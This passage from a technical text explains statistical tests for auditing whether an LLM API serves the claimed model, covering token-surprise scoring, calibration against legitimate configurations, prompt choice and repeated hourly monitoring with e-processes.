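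*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The auditor needs the published weights, but no reference answers to the audited prompts. The test runs the claimed model over each answer and computes each token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. It subtracts the average surprise of the model's own choices, adds up the differences over the answer, and divides by their standard deviation.

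If the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a one-word answer scores −0.33 for the likely word and 3 for the unlikely one. Legitimate changes in settings, such as a different temperature, shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. Answers from another model tend to stay above 3 after this adjustment.

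The auditor sets the threshold for the count using a composite null of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor generates answers to other prompts and finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the largest of these counts. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it was 7 out of 200.

The highest false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The Hamming test, recalibrated to the same list of configurations, had no power in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared the two tests. Their version of the Hamming test used two answers per prompt instead of ten, but its power was also zero in a separate check with ten.

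The list has to be realistic. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits. With the full list, it still flagged an endpoint that adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. With long answers, it also nearly always missed one close substitute, the previous release of the same model on its developer's platform.

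### Quality and choice of prompts

A rejection does not show that the answers got worse. Gao and colleagues measured how often each version of Llama-3.1 8B solved a set of coding problems. The published 32-bit weights solved 67% and Fireworks' endpoint solved 68%, yet the test rejected Fireworks' endpoint every time on those same prompts. The test also rejected Perplexity's endpoint every time, and that endpoint solved 6%. The 16-bit weights, which the audit accepts as legitimate, solved only 39%. The MMD and the gap in accuracy were moderately correlated, so a large MMD is a good reason to read the answers.

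An auditor who cares about meaning can compare answers by the similarity of their encoder features, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) do in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. Two wordings of the same treatment recommendation should then count as nearly the same. As with image encoders, a pass means only that the test found no difference in the features.

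The result also holds only for the prompts in the test. In one comparison, the Hamming test detected 8-bit weights in 11% of trials with English Wikipedia prompts and in 100% with French ones. A service could match the reference on encyclopedia text but differ on medical questions. A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts could send them to the genuine model and all other requests to a cheaper one. Auditors can make this harder by using new prompts that resemble ordinary requests.

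### Testing every hour

Hourly monitoring means 8,760 tests a year. A service that never changes would produce about 438 false alarms at the 0.05 level and about 88 at the 0.01 level. Farran (*When Your Model Stops Working*, 2026) points out that any test designed for a single sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps applying it. In experiments with simulated drift, *Who Drifted* (2026) found that a 0.05-level test repeated at every observation raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one data set and 67% in another.

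Dividing the significance level by the number of tests works only if the auditor knows in advance when monitoring will stop. For hourly monitoring of log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues raised an alarm only when the statistic exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was large in absolute terms. This rule limits false alarms, but it has no stated false-alarm rate and will miss small changes that a single test could detect.

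Farran and *Who Drifted* both use an e-process, a running score of the evidence that a change has occurred. The score starts at 1, and its expected value never rises above 1 while nothing has changed, so the probability of a false alarm from the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. An auditor can therefore check the score every hour and stop at any time. This protection can delay detection. In Farran's experiments, which monitored a forecasting model's predictions, the method took substantially longer than its competitors to detect a drift that affected only part of the data.
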